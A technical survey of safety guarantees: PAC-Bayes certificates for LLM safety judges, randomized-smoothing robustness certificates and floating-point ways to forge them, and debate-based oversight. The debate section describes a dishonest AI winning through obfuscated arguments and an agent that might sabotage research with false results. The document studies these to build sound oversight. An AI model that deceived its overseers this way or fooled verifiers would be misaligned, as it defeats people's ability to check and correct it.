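Researchers have found two main ways to reduce the KL divergence. One is to replace the single network with a random one, whose weights are drawn from a distribution Q optimised to make the bound small. If many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, Q can spread over all of them and stay closer to P. Dziugaite and Roy used this method in 2017 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for small networks with many more parameters than training examples. The certificate applies to the random network, so it does not cover a fixed network that a developer takes from the middle of Q and deploys.

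The other way is compression. The developer fixes a coding scheme in advance and assigns a prior probability of about 2^(−b) to a model that takes b bits to encode, which makes the KL divergence about 0.69b. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues used this method to get non-vacuous bounds for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, after heavy compression and fine-tuning. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that such a bound covers only the modified model, and that nobody has controlled how far that model differs from the original.

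### Judges with an 80-bit adaptor

That objection does not apply if the developer deploys the compressed model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, gave PAC-Bayes guarantees for judges, which are language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five existing safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They took the original model as given in the prior, so the KL divergence depends only on the adaptor, the small set of changes made in fine-tuning.

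An ordinary adaptor, of a type called LoRA, still takes too many bits to give a useful bound. On the largest dataset, these adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even the shortest would give a gap of 0.96 under the standard formula with 300,567 examples. Lamb and colleagues designed a much smaller type, LoRA-GT, with as few as one trainable number per layer. They round each number to 2 or 4 bits and store one 16-bit scale for the whole adaptor. For a 32-layer model, the smallest version takes 80 bits. Its KL divergence, including the code for its length, is about 63, which gives a gap of 0.21 with 792 examples.

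The table gives the range across the five models with LoRA-GT adaptors, at 95 percent confidence. Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula than the standard one.

| Dataset | Examples | Measured test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

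With ordinary LoRA, every certificate was 100 percent, although those judges usually made fewer mistakes than the ones trained with LoRA-GT. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT raised the test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. On Aegis, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard model had an error of 11.8 percent with LoRA and 28.2 percent with LoRA-GT. A developer who chose between these two by their certificates would pick the LoRA-GT version, which makes more than twice as many mistakes.

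The certificate covers only the judge with the rounded adaptor, not a judge running the adaptor at full precision. The certified judge is a single fixed model, so a developer can deploy that exact model.

The prior must also be independent of the examples, so the original safety model must not have been trained on them. Lamb and colleagues report knowing of no such overlap, but the datasets are public and other companies trained the models. If a model had been trained on the examples, its low error on them would partly reflect memorization, and the bound would include no penalty for that.

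### A compressed student in place of its teacher

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the compression method to models that learn by producing answers that a program checks. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and trained a teacher with a large adaptor. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher using only 3,984 adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The teacher's size doesn't loosen the bound, because the bound depends on the final model and not on how it was produced.

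A language model samples its answers at random, which adds a second source of chance to the choice of questions. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in sampling as a separate input, drawn from the same distribution for every model. The answer is then a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the model, so the usual proof applies. To save computation, they measured accuracy on 4,096 of the training questions, with 64 answers to each, and added a margin of 2.2 points to account for the subsampling.

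They report accuracies, certified at 95 percent confidence, that are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The last column below follows from their formula and the published description lengths.

| Task | Training questions | Student's adaptor | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
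| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The certified accuracies are 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the original Qwen model, so the training taught the student something that carries over to new questions of the same kind. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy, but the bound covers only the student, so a developer who deploys the more accurate teacher cannot quote it. The condition on the prior matters here too, because some of the general-knowledge questions come from benchmarks that had been public for years before Qwen3.5 appeared.

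### Attempts to certify the unmodified model

A developer who adapts a model by rewriting its prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so a bound over prompts can cover the model as it is. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) set the prior probability of a prompt to the probability that a language model assigns to its text. They searched for prompts that make Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, using at most 160 labelled examples. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best bound, with a KL divergence of only 17.4. The bound on its error was 47 percent at 90 percent confidence, and its measured test error was 11 percent. A long, detailed prompt had a KL divergence of 83 and a bound of 163 percent. Because there were so few examples, three of the six bounds were above 100 percent, and even the best was only slightly below the 50 percent error expected from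 random guessing.

Bazinet and colleagues certify an unmodified network through a simpler surrogate. Whenever the network makes a mistake, either the surrogate makes a mistake too or the two disagree. The network's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The surrogate needs its own certificate, but estimating the disagreement rate requires only fresh, unlabeled inputs. They tested this at 99 percent confidence on a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and a larger one, ResNet18, for CIFAR-10 images.

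| Certificate for the surrogate | Bound for the MNIST network | Bound for the CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, random mixture | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Test on labelled data left out of training | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| *Measured test error of the network itself* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave 3.8 × 10²¹ percent for the same ResNet18. But the PAC-Bayes part of the training contributed little to the PAC-Bayes figure of 28.1 percent. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the surrogate on 60 or 70 percent of the training data, centred the prior on the result, and certified the surrogate on the rest of the data. The final KL divergence was 1.6, so the surrogate had hardly changed since that first stage, and its certificate of 14.0 percent is little more than a test result on unseen data. The other half of the 28.1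 percent comes from disagreement.

Language models were harder to bound tightly. On Amazon reviews, the method bounded GPT-2's loss at 0.152, though the measured loss was 0.010 and the largest possible loss is 0.18.

The disagreement term alone can bound the gap in error rate between a compressed copy and the deployed original. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of the language models GPT-2 and DistilBERT to 4 bits. In the best case for each model, they bounded this gap at about 2 percentage points. Suppose a developer's copy has a certified error of at most 17 percent and disagrees with the deployed model on 3 percent of 10,000 fresh inputs. With a 1.2-point margin for sampling error, the deployed model's error is at most about 21 percent. If the copy's certified error and the disagreement estimate each hold with 95 percent confidence, the combined bound holds with at least 90 percent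 confidence.

Than and Phan claim their bound needs neither a surrogate nor a short description. They divide the space of images into 200 regions, count the training images in each, and compute a margin from the counts. They report bounds for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million parameters. For ConvNeXt Large, the training error is 3.8 percent, the bound is 30.3 percent, and the measured test error is 15.6 percent.

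The theorem behind these figures is false. For a given division into regions, the formula adds the same margin to every network's training error, which is 26.5, 32.0 or 36.7 percentage points for the three divisions tested. A program that stores all 1.28 million training images with their labels, and gives a wrong answer for any other image, has a training error of 0. The theorem would therefore certify an error of at most 36.7 percent, but the program's error on new images is nearly 100 percent. The proof mistakenly treats the training images as a fresh sample for a model fixed in advance, although the model depends on them.

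A PAC-Bayes bound passes the same test. Choosing among 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits per image, so the program needs at least 12.8 million bits for the labels alone. The bound on its error is then at least 186 percent, which is true but vacuous. Any bound that adds a fixed margin of less than 100 percentage points to every model's training error fails as Than and Phan's does.

### What 10,000 fresh examples would give

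The simplest alternative is to test the finished model on labelled examples not used to build it. The model is fixed before the test, so the margin contains no KL term. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.012 for 10,000 examples at 95 percent confidence. A PAC-Bayes bound computed on 60,000 training examples matches this only if the KL divergence is below about 9 nats, equivalent to describing the model in 13 bits. The test also works for any model at full precision, without access to its weights.

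The papers' results favour a held-out test when there is enough data to set some aside. Lamb and colleagues found that the test gave the tighter bound once they held out around 10 percent of the examples on the two small datasets (about 80 examples for Egida) and 1 percent on Aegis. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for fresh questions that does not depend on the description length. If they had kept their 4,096 questions out of training, the gap would have been 2.4 points instead of 6 to 11, and they could have certified the teacher too. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. Testing the network directly on those images and their labels would have given a bound of about 7.4 percent.

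PAC-Bayes has an advantage when labels are very scarce, because the developer can use every example for both training and certification. With very small test sets, Lamb and colleagues' certificates were tighter than the test-based ones by up to 27 points on Egida. The bound also holds for all models at once, so a developer can compare many of them on the same data with no penalty beyond recording the choice. A held-out test needs only a small correction for this. Picking the best of 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 examples raises the margin from 0.012 to 0.022.

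Lamb and colleagues also value PAC-Bayes because it helps explain why models generalise. Their certificates get tighter as adaptors take fewer bits to encode, whereas a held-out test gives two models with equal test errors the same bound, even if one takes a thousand times as many bits. For a safety claim about one finished model, the bound doesn't need to reflect the model's length, because the test measures the error directly.

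Neither method covers distribution shift, so detecting it requires separate monitoring. Lamb and colleagues say that a judge's certificate becomes invalid if a different model produces the responses, or if the sampling settings, system prompt or user prompts change. The certificate covers adversarial prompts only if the certification examples include them in the same proportion. A routine update to the monitored model therefore ends the guarantee, even if the judge is unchanged. With a fixed adaptor, renewing the guarantee takes one pass over newly labelled examples.

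### Wording the claim

The tightest error certificate for a judge was 16.9 percent, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on BeaverTails. A developer who deployed that judge could write:

"Qwen3Guard 8B with this 2-bit adaptor gives a different label from the reference on at most 16.9 percent of prompt–response pairs drawn from the distribution that produced our 300,567 certification examples. The method gives a false bound for at most 5 percent of certification sets drawn this way. We assume that the examples are independent and that nobody used them to train the base model. The guarantee no longer applies if the monitored model, its settings or its users' prompts change."

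The 5 percent accounts for chance in which certification examples were drawn. It doesn't measure how sure the judge is of any particular answer. The 16.9 percent is an average over the whole distribution.

A common overstatement would be that the judge "is mathematically proven to catch at least 83 percent of unsafe responses". This omits the distribution and the assumptions, and presents an overall error rate as a detection rate. If one response in ten is unsafe, a judge that calls every response safe catches no unsafe responses, yet its error rate is only 10 percent, well within the bound.

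## Certified robustness: a proof that covers a small ball around each input

A PAC-Bayes bound limits a model's average error over one distribution, so it does not help against someone who searches for an input that causes a mistake. Such inputs are easy to find for image classifiers. An attacker can usually change a correctly classified image so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network gives it another label. Researchers have proposed many defences against these altered images, called *adversarial examples*, but stronger attacks have broken most of them.

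A *robustness certificate* is a proof that a classifier's label for a particular input stays the same under any change smaller than a stated size, called the *certified radius*. Most certificates measure size as Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. The images within the radius then form a ball around the original. A change of length 1 could take one value from black to full brightness, or shift 1,000 values by 8 out of 255 brightness levels each.

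### How noise produces a certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard form of *randomised smoothing*, a method that works with a base classifier of any size or design. It has four steps:

1. Pick a noise level σ and make many copies of the image, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
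2. Run the base classifier on each copy and take the most common label, A. The *smoothed classifier* is the rule that returns whichever label is most probable over all possible noise.
3. Use the votes to calculate a lower confidence limit on pA, the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the label A.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, certify that the smoothed classifier returns A after any change shorter than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), with the limit in place of pA. Otherwise, abstain.

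Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the image after an attacker changes it by δ. Because the clouds overlap, the base classifier cannot favour A in one and almost never return it in the other. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which returns A on one side and another label on the other. After the change, its probability of returning A falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. This probability stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA alone.

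This bound is finite, and only pA has to come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the label and another 100,000 to bound pA, allowing a 0.001 chance that the bound is wrong.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the label A. By the same reasoning as for the thousand clean tests, pA is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, even for a program that gives every image the same label and is therefore robust to changes of any size. If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies get a different label, R falls to about 2.3σ. A million samples would raise the maximum only to about 4.35σ, so someone who wants a large radius needs more noise, which makes the image harder for the base classifier to recognise.

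The certificate depends on four conditions:

- The change is shorter than R in Euclidean length. Other measures of size need their own certificates.
- The claim is about the smoothed classifier. The base network gets no guarantee. In use, the system estimates the smoothed label from a limited number of votes, and an attacker inside the ball can make the vote close enough that the system often abstains.
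- The computer calculates with exact real numbers.
- The noise consists of independent draws from a true normal distribution, and the base classifier's answers do not depend on earlier inputs.

A developer can meet the first two by wording the claim carefully. No ordinary computer meets the other two exactly.

### False certificates from rounding

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this rounding can destroy the overlap the proof needs. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, rounding makes some results impossible, and which ones depends on the original value. This hardly matters for a single pixel value, but the effect accumulates across many. If each of 1,536 values, half of those in a small CIFAR-10 image,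 has a 99 percent chance of being consistent with a neighbouring image, the chance that all of them are is about 2 in 10 million. A base classifier that detects these rounding patterns can tell the noisy copies of two nearly identical images apart, so the votes around one image give almost no information about the other.

Voráček and Hein built classifiers with this fault. In a one-dimensional example, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the smoothed classifier gave a different answer only 0.82 away. They also built a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups. By the usual standards, it received a correct certificate of radius 3 for each of 1,000 test images, yet each of them had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew the test images in advance could use such a model to pass an official robustness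 test.

No such problem was found in ordinary networks. In one comparison on 500 images, the standard procedure certified 60.2 percent at radius 0.5 and the repaired version certified 60.0 percent. The repair rounds every noisy image to a fixed grid of values and draws the grid values directly, using probabilities calculated in advance to sufficient precision. It needs only a source of fair coin flips. Certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82 if the developer reuses the same noise for every image, and about 32 seconds with fresh noise for each. Reuse keeps each certificate valid, but false certificates may then occur together.

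Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied a simpler fault, in which rounding makes the calculated radius slightly too large. They searched just inside the radius for inputs that changed the label. No such inputs should exist, but they found some for several kinds of model. The table separates results where the size of the change to the input was measured in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can underestimate it, from those where it was measured by an upper bound on the true size.

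| Certified model | Success rate, ordinary arithmetic | Success rate, upper bound on true length |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of handwritten digits | up to 23% | up to 0.16% |
| Small neural network, bound-propagation verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Small neural network, integer-programming verifier | 16% | not tested |

The last column is the stricter test of whether a certificate is false, but many of the violations it includes have little practical importance. In one digit example, the change was inside the certified radius by one unit in the 13th decimal place, so an attacker gained nothing over a change just outside it. But rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear model where the error in the radius reached about 1,000, so subtracting a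 small safety margin does not always work. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards. Reporting the lower limit of the radius reduced the success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21 percent against randomised smoothing, but this figure is doubtful. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suggest that chance in the voting may explain it. The attack tried 1,000 altered images for each original and counted any flipped majority as a success. If the true share of votes for the right label is 55 percent, that label loses a vote among 100 noisy copies about 13 percent of the time, so 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a flip. The reported rates fell sharply when more noisy copies were used, from 21 to 5 percent at the highest noise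 level, as would be expected if chance were the cause.

### Proving the code correct is not enough

Later work studied certifiers that use a Lipschitz constant instead of random noise. The constant limits how much the gap between the network's top score and another score can change per unit of change in the input. If the gap is larger than the constant times ε, no change of length ε or less can flip the label. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes two bugs and a floating-point flaw in an existing certifier of this kind. One bug let someone who chose a model's initial weights get certificates for inputs that were not robust. The paper's own certifier avoids these faults by using a machine-checked proof and calculating in exact fractions.

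But the network itself runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the verified certifier on three normally trained image models. At the usual radii, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificates for test images. Murray then changed the weights in a way that cancels out in exact arithmetic but magnifies rounding errors about a millionfold. The models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier could not detect the change. The search then refuted 0.25 percent of the certificates for handwritten digits, 2.5 percent for clothing images and 7.9 percent for CIFAR-10. These figures are lower bounds because the search can miss false certificates.

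Murray's repair adds a bound on the rounding error at every point in the ball and certifies an input only if the gap between scores exceeds this added amount. It rejected every certificate the search had refuted and took milliseconds per input. It rejected few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding error before deployment recovered most of those lost. Rounding may pose little risk to a developer who trained the model normally, but a buyer who receives the weights from someone else needs a certificate that accounts for it.

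The hardware also matters because it can change the order of additions, which affects floating-point sums. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave normally in most settings but switch to harmful behaviour under a particular order or precision of operations. Every verifier they tested missed this. A certificate for a deployed network should therefore specify the number format, software and hardware it covers, or bound the result for every order of additions the hardware might use.

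### Certified accuracy on standard images

*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 percent at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, 37 percent at 1.0 and 19 percent at 2.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives more recent figures. Its fixed-noise baseline uses a 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues, in which an image-generating model removes much of the noise before classification. All results in the table use 10,000 samples per image.

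| Images and noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet, σ chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
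| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples. Even when all 10,000 votes agree, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. A zero beyond that radius does not show that an attack there would succeed.

The third row shows Sun and colleagues' own method. It uses one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and another to label the image, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The certificate remains valid because the noise level provably stays constant inside that radius. On ImageNet, the method still certifies some images at radius 2.0 and stays within about 4 points of the σ = 0.5 baseline at smaller radii. Certification takes about 23 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, compared with 14 for standard smoothing.

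*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Its comparison of earlier methods also shows why smoothing cannot simply be added to a finished network. On CIFAR-10, with perturbation size measured as the sum of the absolute changes, networks trained without noise reached only 10 to 13 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten classes. With noise added during training, the same methods reached 56 to 70 percent.

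### Certificates for language models

One cannot add Gaussian noise to a word, so many text certificates count changed *tokens*, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies this to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. Its classifier votes on whether a prompt is harmful, with one vote for each of many random samples of k of the prompt's N tokens. If an attacker changes R tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of the changed tokens is C(N − R, k)/C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Only the votes from those samples are sure to stay the same, so even if the original vote is unanimous, the certificate holds only when this chance is above 1/2.

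For a prompt of 100 tokens and samples of 10, the chance that a sample contains none of the changed tokens is 52 percent with six changes and 47 percent with seven, so the certificate can cover at most six. With samples of 50, it cannot cover even one. Smaller samples tolerate more changes but leave the classifier less text to judge. *CluCERT* (2025) similarly argues that masking words disrupts grammar and meaning, and that the certificates from such methods are ineffective against attacks that rephrase a text without changing its meaning. Its own method filters the text first and calculates the radius for the filtered version.

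Computation time is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that certificates usually take tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. At one second per answer, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours if run one after another. The paper studies how the radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples, so that developers can use fewer.

Certification is more manageable for narrow classification tasks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples per input with σ = 0.25 and reported certified accuracies of 59 to 82 percent. Attacks designed against a different model failed on 91 to 100 percent of inputs. The attack figures exclude inputs that the detector had already misclassified, so the gap between the two ranges makes the certificates look more conservative than they are.

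The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certification in systems that handle both images and text is best suited to single components, such as the part that processes images. Certifying the whole path from input to written answer remains difficult, so current guarantees do not cover most attacks on how a model follows instructions.

### Whether a small ball is worth certifying

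Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". An attacker can move an image far outside the ball by rotating it or by making a change that is tiny by another measure. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so raising each by one brightness level is a change of length 1.5. Nobody would notice it, but a certificate of radius 1 does not cover it. Adding a sticker that covers 30 × 30 pixels and changes each value by half its range is a change of length 26, far beyond every radius in the table.

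Cullen and colleagues also point out that a wrong answer can be certified. A certificate shows that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, not that the label is right or that nobody has already tampered with the image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because researchers know the correct labels of the test images. In deployment the correct labels are unknown, and users who treat a certificate as a sign of safety may neglect other defences.

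Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certification within a ball as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Nobody can formally define the set of all images that mean the same to a person. If a second network judged similarity instead, an attacker could fool both networks. A ball is precise enough to prove something about, and the proof also covers attacks within the ball that nobody has invented yet. Some researchers have extended the method by certifying a range of rotation angles instead of pixel changes.

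Certificates can be used without access to the original image. This matters because a range check on inputs cannot measure how far an image is from an original the system never saw. If the system certifies the image it receives at radius ε, and the attacker changed the original by less than ε, then the original is within the certified radius and would have got the same label. If the system refuses every input it cannot certify, an attacker working within that budget cannot change the answer but can still cause a refusal.

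The two papers agree on most of the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee improves security, but expect people to mistake it for a complete one. That risk is a reason to state the limits with every certificate rather than to stop issuing certificates. A certificate is useful against an attacker who must keep pixel changes tiny, but it offers almost no protection from one who can place a sticker in the scene.

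A developer using the repaired form of smoothing could say of a single photograph: "The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labels this image a stop sign, and no pixel change of Euclidean length below 1.0 alters that label. Our procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most 0.001. We have not shown that the label is correct, and we make no claim about rotations, stickers or the network without smoothing." This 0.001 bound applies to each image separately, so a service that certifies a million images should expect up to 1,000 false certificates.

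## Training by debate: a safety case that rests on asymptotic guarantees

When an AI system does research or writes large programs, people may be unable to tell which of its answers are right, and so unable to reliably reward the right ones in training. Alignment researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. If honesty is the winning strategy, enough training should produce an honest system.

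UK AISI wants to support this reasoning with an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that training will meet a specification, such as honesty, given good enough human data, enough training time and a large enough network. Separate evidence has to show that actual training converges. Resolution, a nonprofit co-founded in 2026 by members of AISI's alignment team, notes that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It will prove theorems that rely on assumptions about training, and its experimenters will try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. It does not aim to prove a guarantee for neural networks.

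AISI prefers this approach to testing alone because tests of current models may provide too little evidence about much stronger ones. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and was AISI's chief scientist before he co-founded Resolution, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the developers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Full formal verification would avoid this problem, but AISI thinks it may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee can also cover systems nobody has built yet.

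### How a liar can win a debate

Suppose an AI system submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes one step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library is installed. A human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. If every claim rests on eight subclaims and the debate goes five levels deep, the judge has to check only one of the 32,768 claims at the bottom.

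This works in theory if the debaters have unlimited computing power, because the honest one can then always find the false subclaim. With limited computing power, a dishonest debater can use an *obfuscated argument*, one that contains a flaw neither debater can find. Beth Barnes discovered this strategy at OpenAI in experiments where people debated physics problems. The dishonest debater gave a long, plausible argument and challenged the opponent to say where it was wrong. The opponent often suspected a flaw but could not find it, so the judge had no reason to reject the argument.

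For example, let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To identify the false claim or claims about the ranges, the honest debater would have to factor x, and RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible. Because of such arguments, AISI wrote in 2025 that, in theory, debate is expected not to converge to approximate honesty.

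### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater does not have to find the flaw. The two AI systems, called Alice and Bob, have different tasks:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the question is yes. Alice gets a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.
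2. Alice breaks the current claim into q subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further.
4. The rules compare Bob's estimates for the new subclaims with the earlier estimate. Alice gains if they differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
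5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates in this comparison.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system knows which. Bob can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error is about 0.01, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

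When Alice is honest and Bob is not, Bob must eventually either contradict an earlier estimate by switching to the truth or disagree with the human judge. The rewards grow each round so that catching Bob late makes up for Alice's earlier losses.

But Bob can also attack a correct argument by spreading small doubts over many subclaims. The protocol therefore needs arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100, since a 1 percent chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure. Any argument with q subclaims is stable with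 ρ = q, so the useful arguments have ρ much smaller than q.

If Alice has no sufficiently stable argument for a true answer, the protocol will not reliably reward that answer. The limit on what a dishonest Alice can earn does not depend on stability. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about how serious obfuscated arguments are. Barnes had always thought the hard part was distinguishing large honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated prevents false conclusions but also discards honest arguments. Irving agreed with the assessment, and said on the podcast a year later that "we don't have a good solution to this problem."

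### What the equilibrium theorem requires

The main result concerns an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve. Here Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. In an α-approximate equilibrium, neither could gain more than α by switching. Let d be the number of levels in the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium, provided that:

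- α is below ε/ρ^(d+1);
- on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, a strategy available to Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, and on all but the same share the argument is ρ-stable;
- Bob can use a circuit of size of order q × 2^(3q) × n × d² × ρ^(2(d+1))/ε², where n is the length of the question in bits and every gate may consult Alice.

The table evaluates these conditions for a debate with eight subclaims per claim, five levels and ρ = 4, with the unknown constant in Bob's size set to 1.

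| Guaranteed accuracy | ε | α must be below | Size allowed for Bob, per bit of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 99.99% | 0.00002 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

The tolerance is small because the rewards grow fourfold per round. The reward for a right answer at the start is 1/4,096, while the reward in the last round can be up to 1. If Alice is wrong on 1 percent of questions, it loses about 2.4 millionths of a point per debate on average, so training has to respond to differences that small.

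These conditions are sufficient, but a much smaller Bob may be good enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's because, when q is fixed, it grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The proof establishes that a suitable Bob exists but does not show how to train one. It constructs Bob's strategy by gradient descent, but each step uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find.

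The first preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three further authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version instead bounds changes in each subclaim's overall probability.

### The four claims of the safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a theorem could support a safety case. Its example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Developers send questions to an offline data centre, where the agent works for about 12 hours and writes a paper. The operators then reset the data centre. The argument that this setup is safe has four main claims.

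| Claim | Resource taken to a limit | Finite evidence that could stand in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Training time, exploration of strategies | Train one player further against a frozen opponent |
| 2. At equilibrium, the error rate is at most ε′ | Players' computing power, quality of human judgement | Trial debates with known answers, tests of stability |
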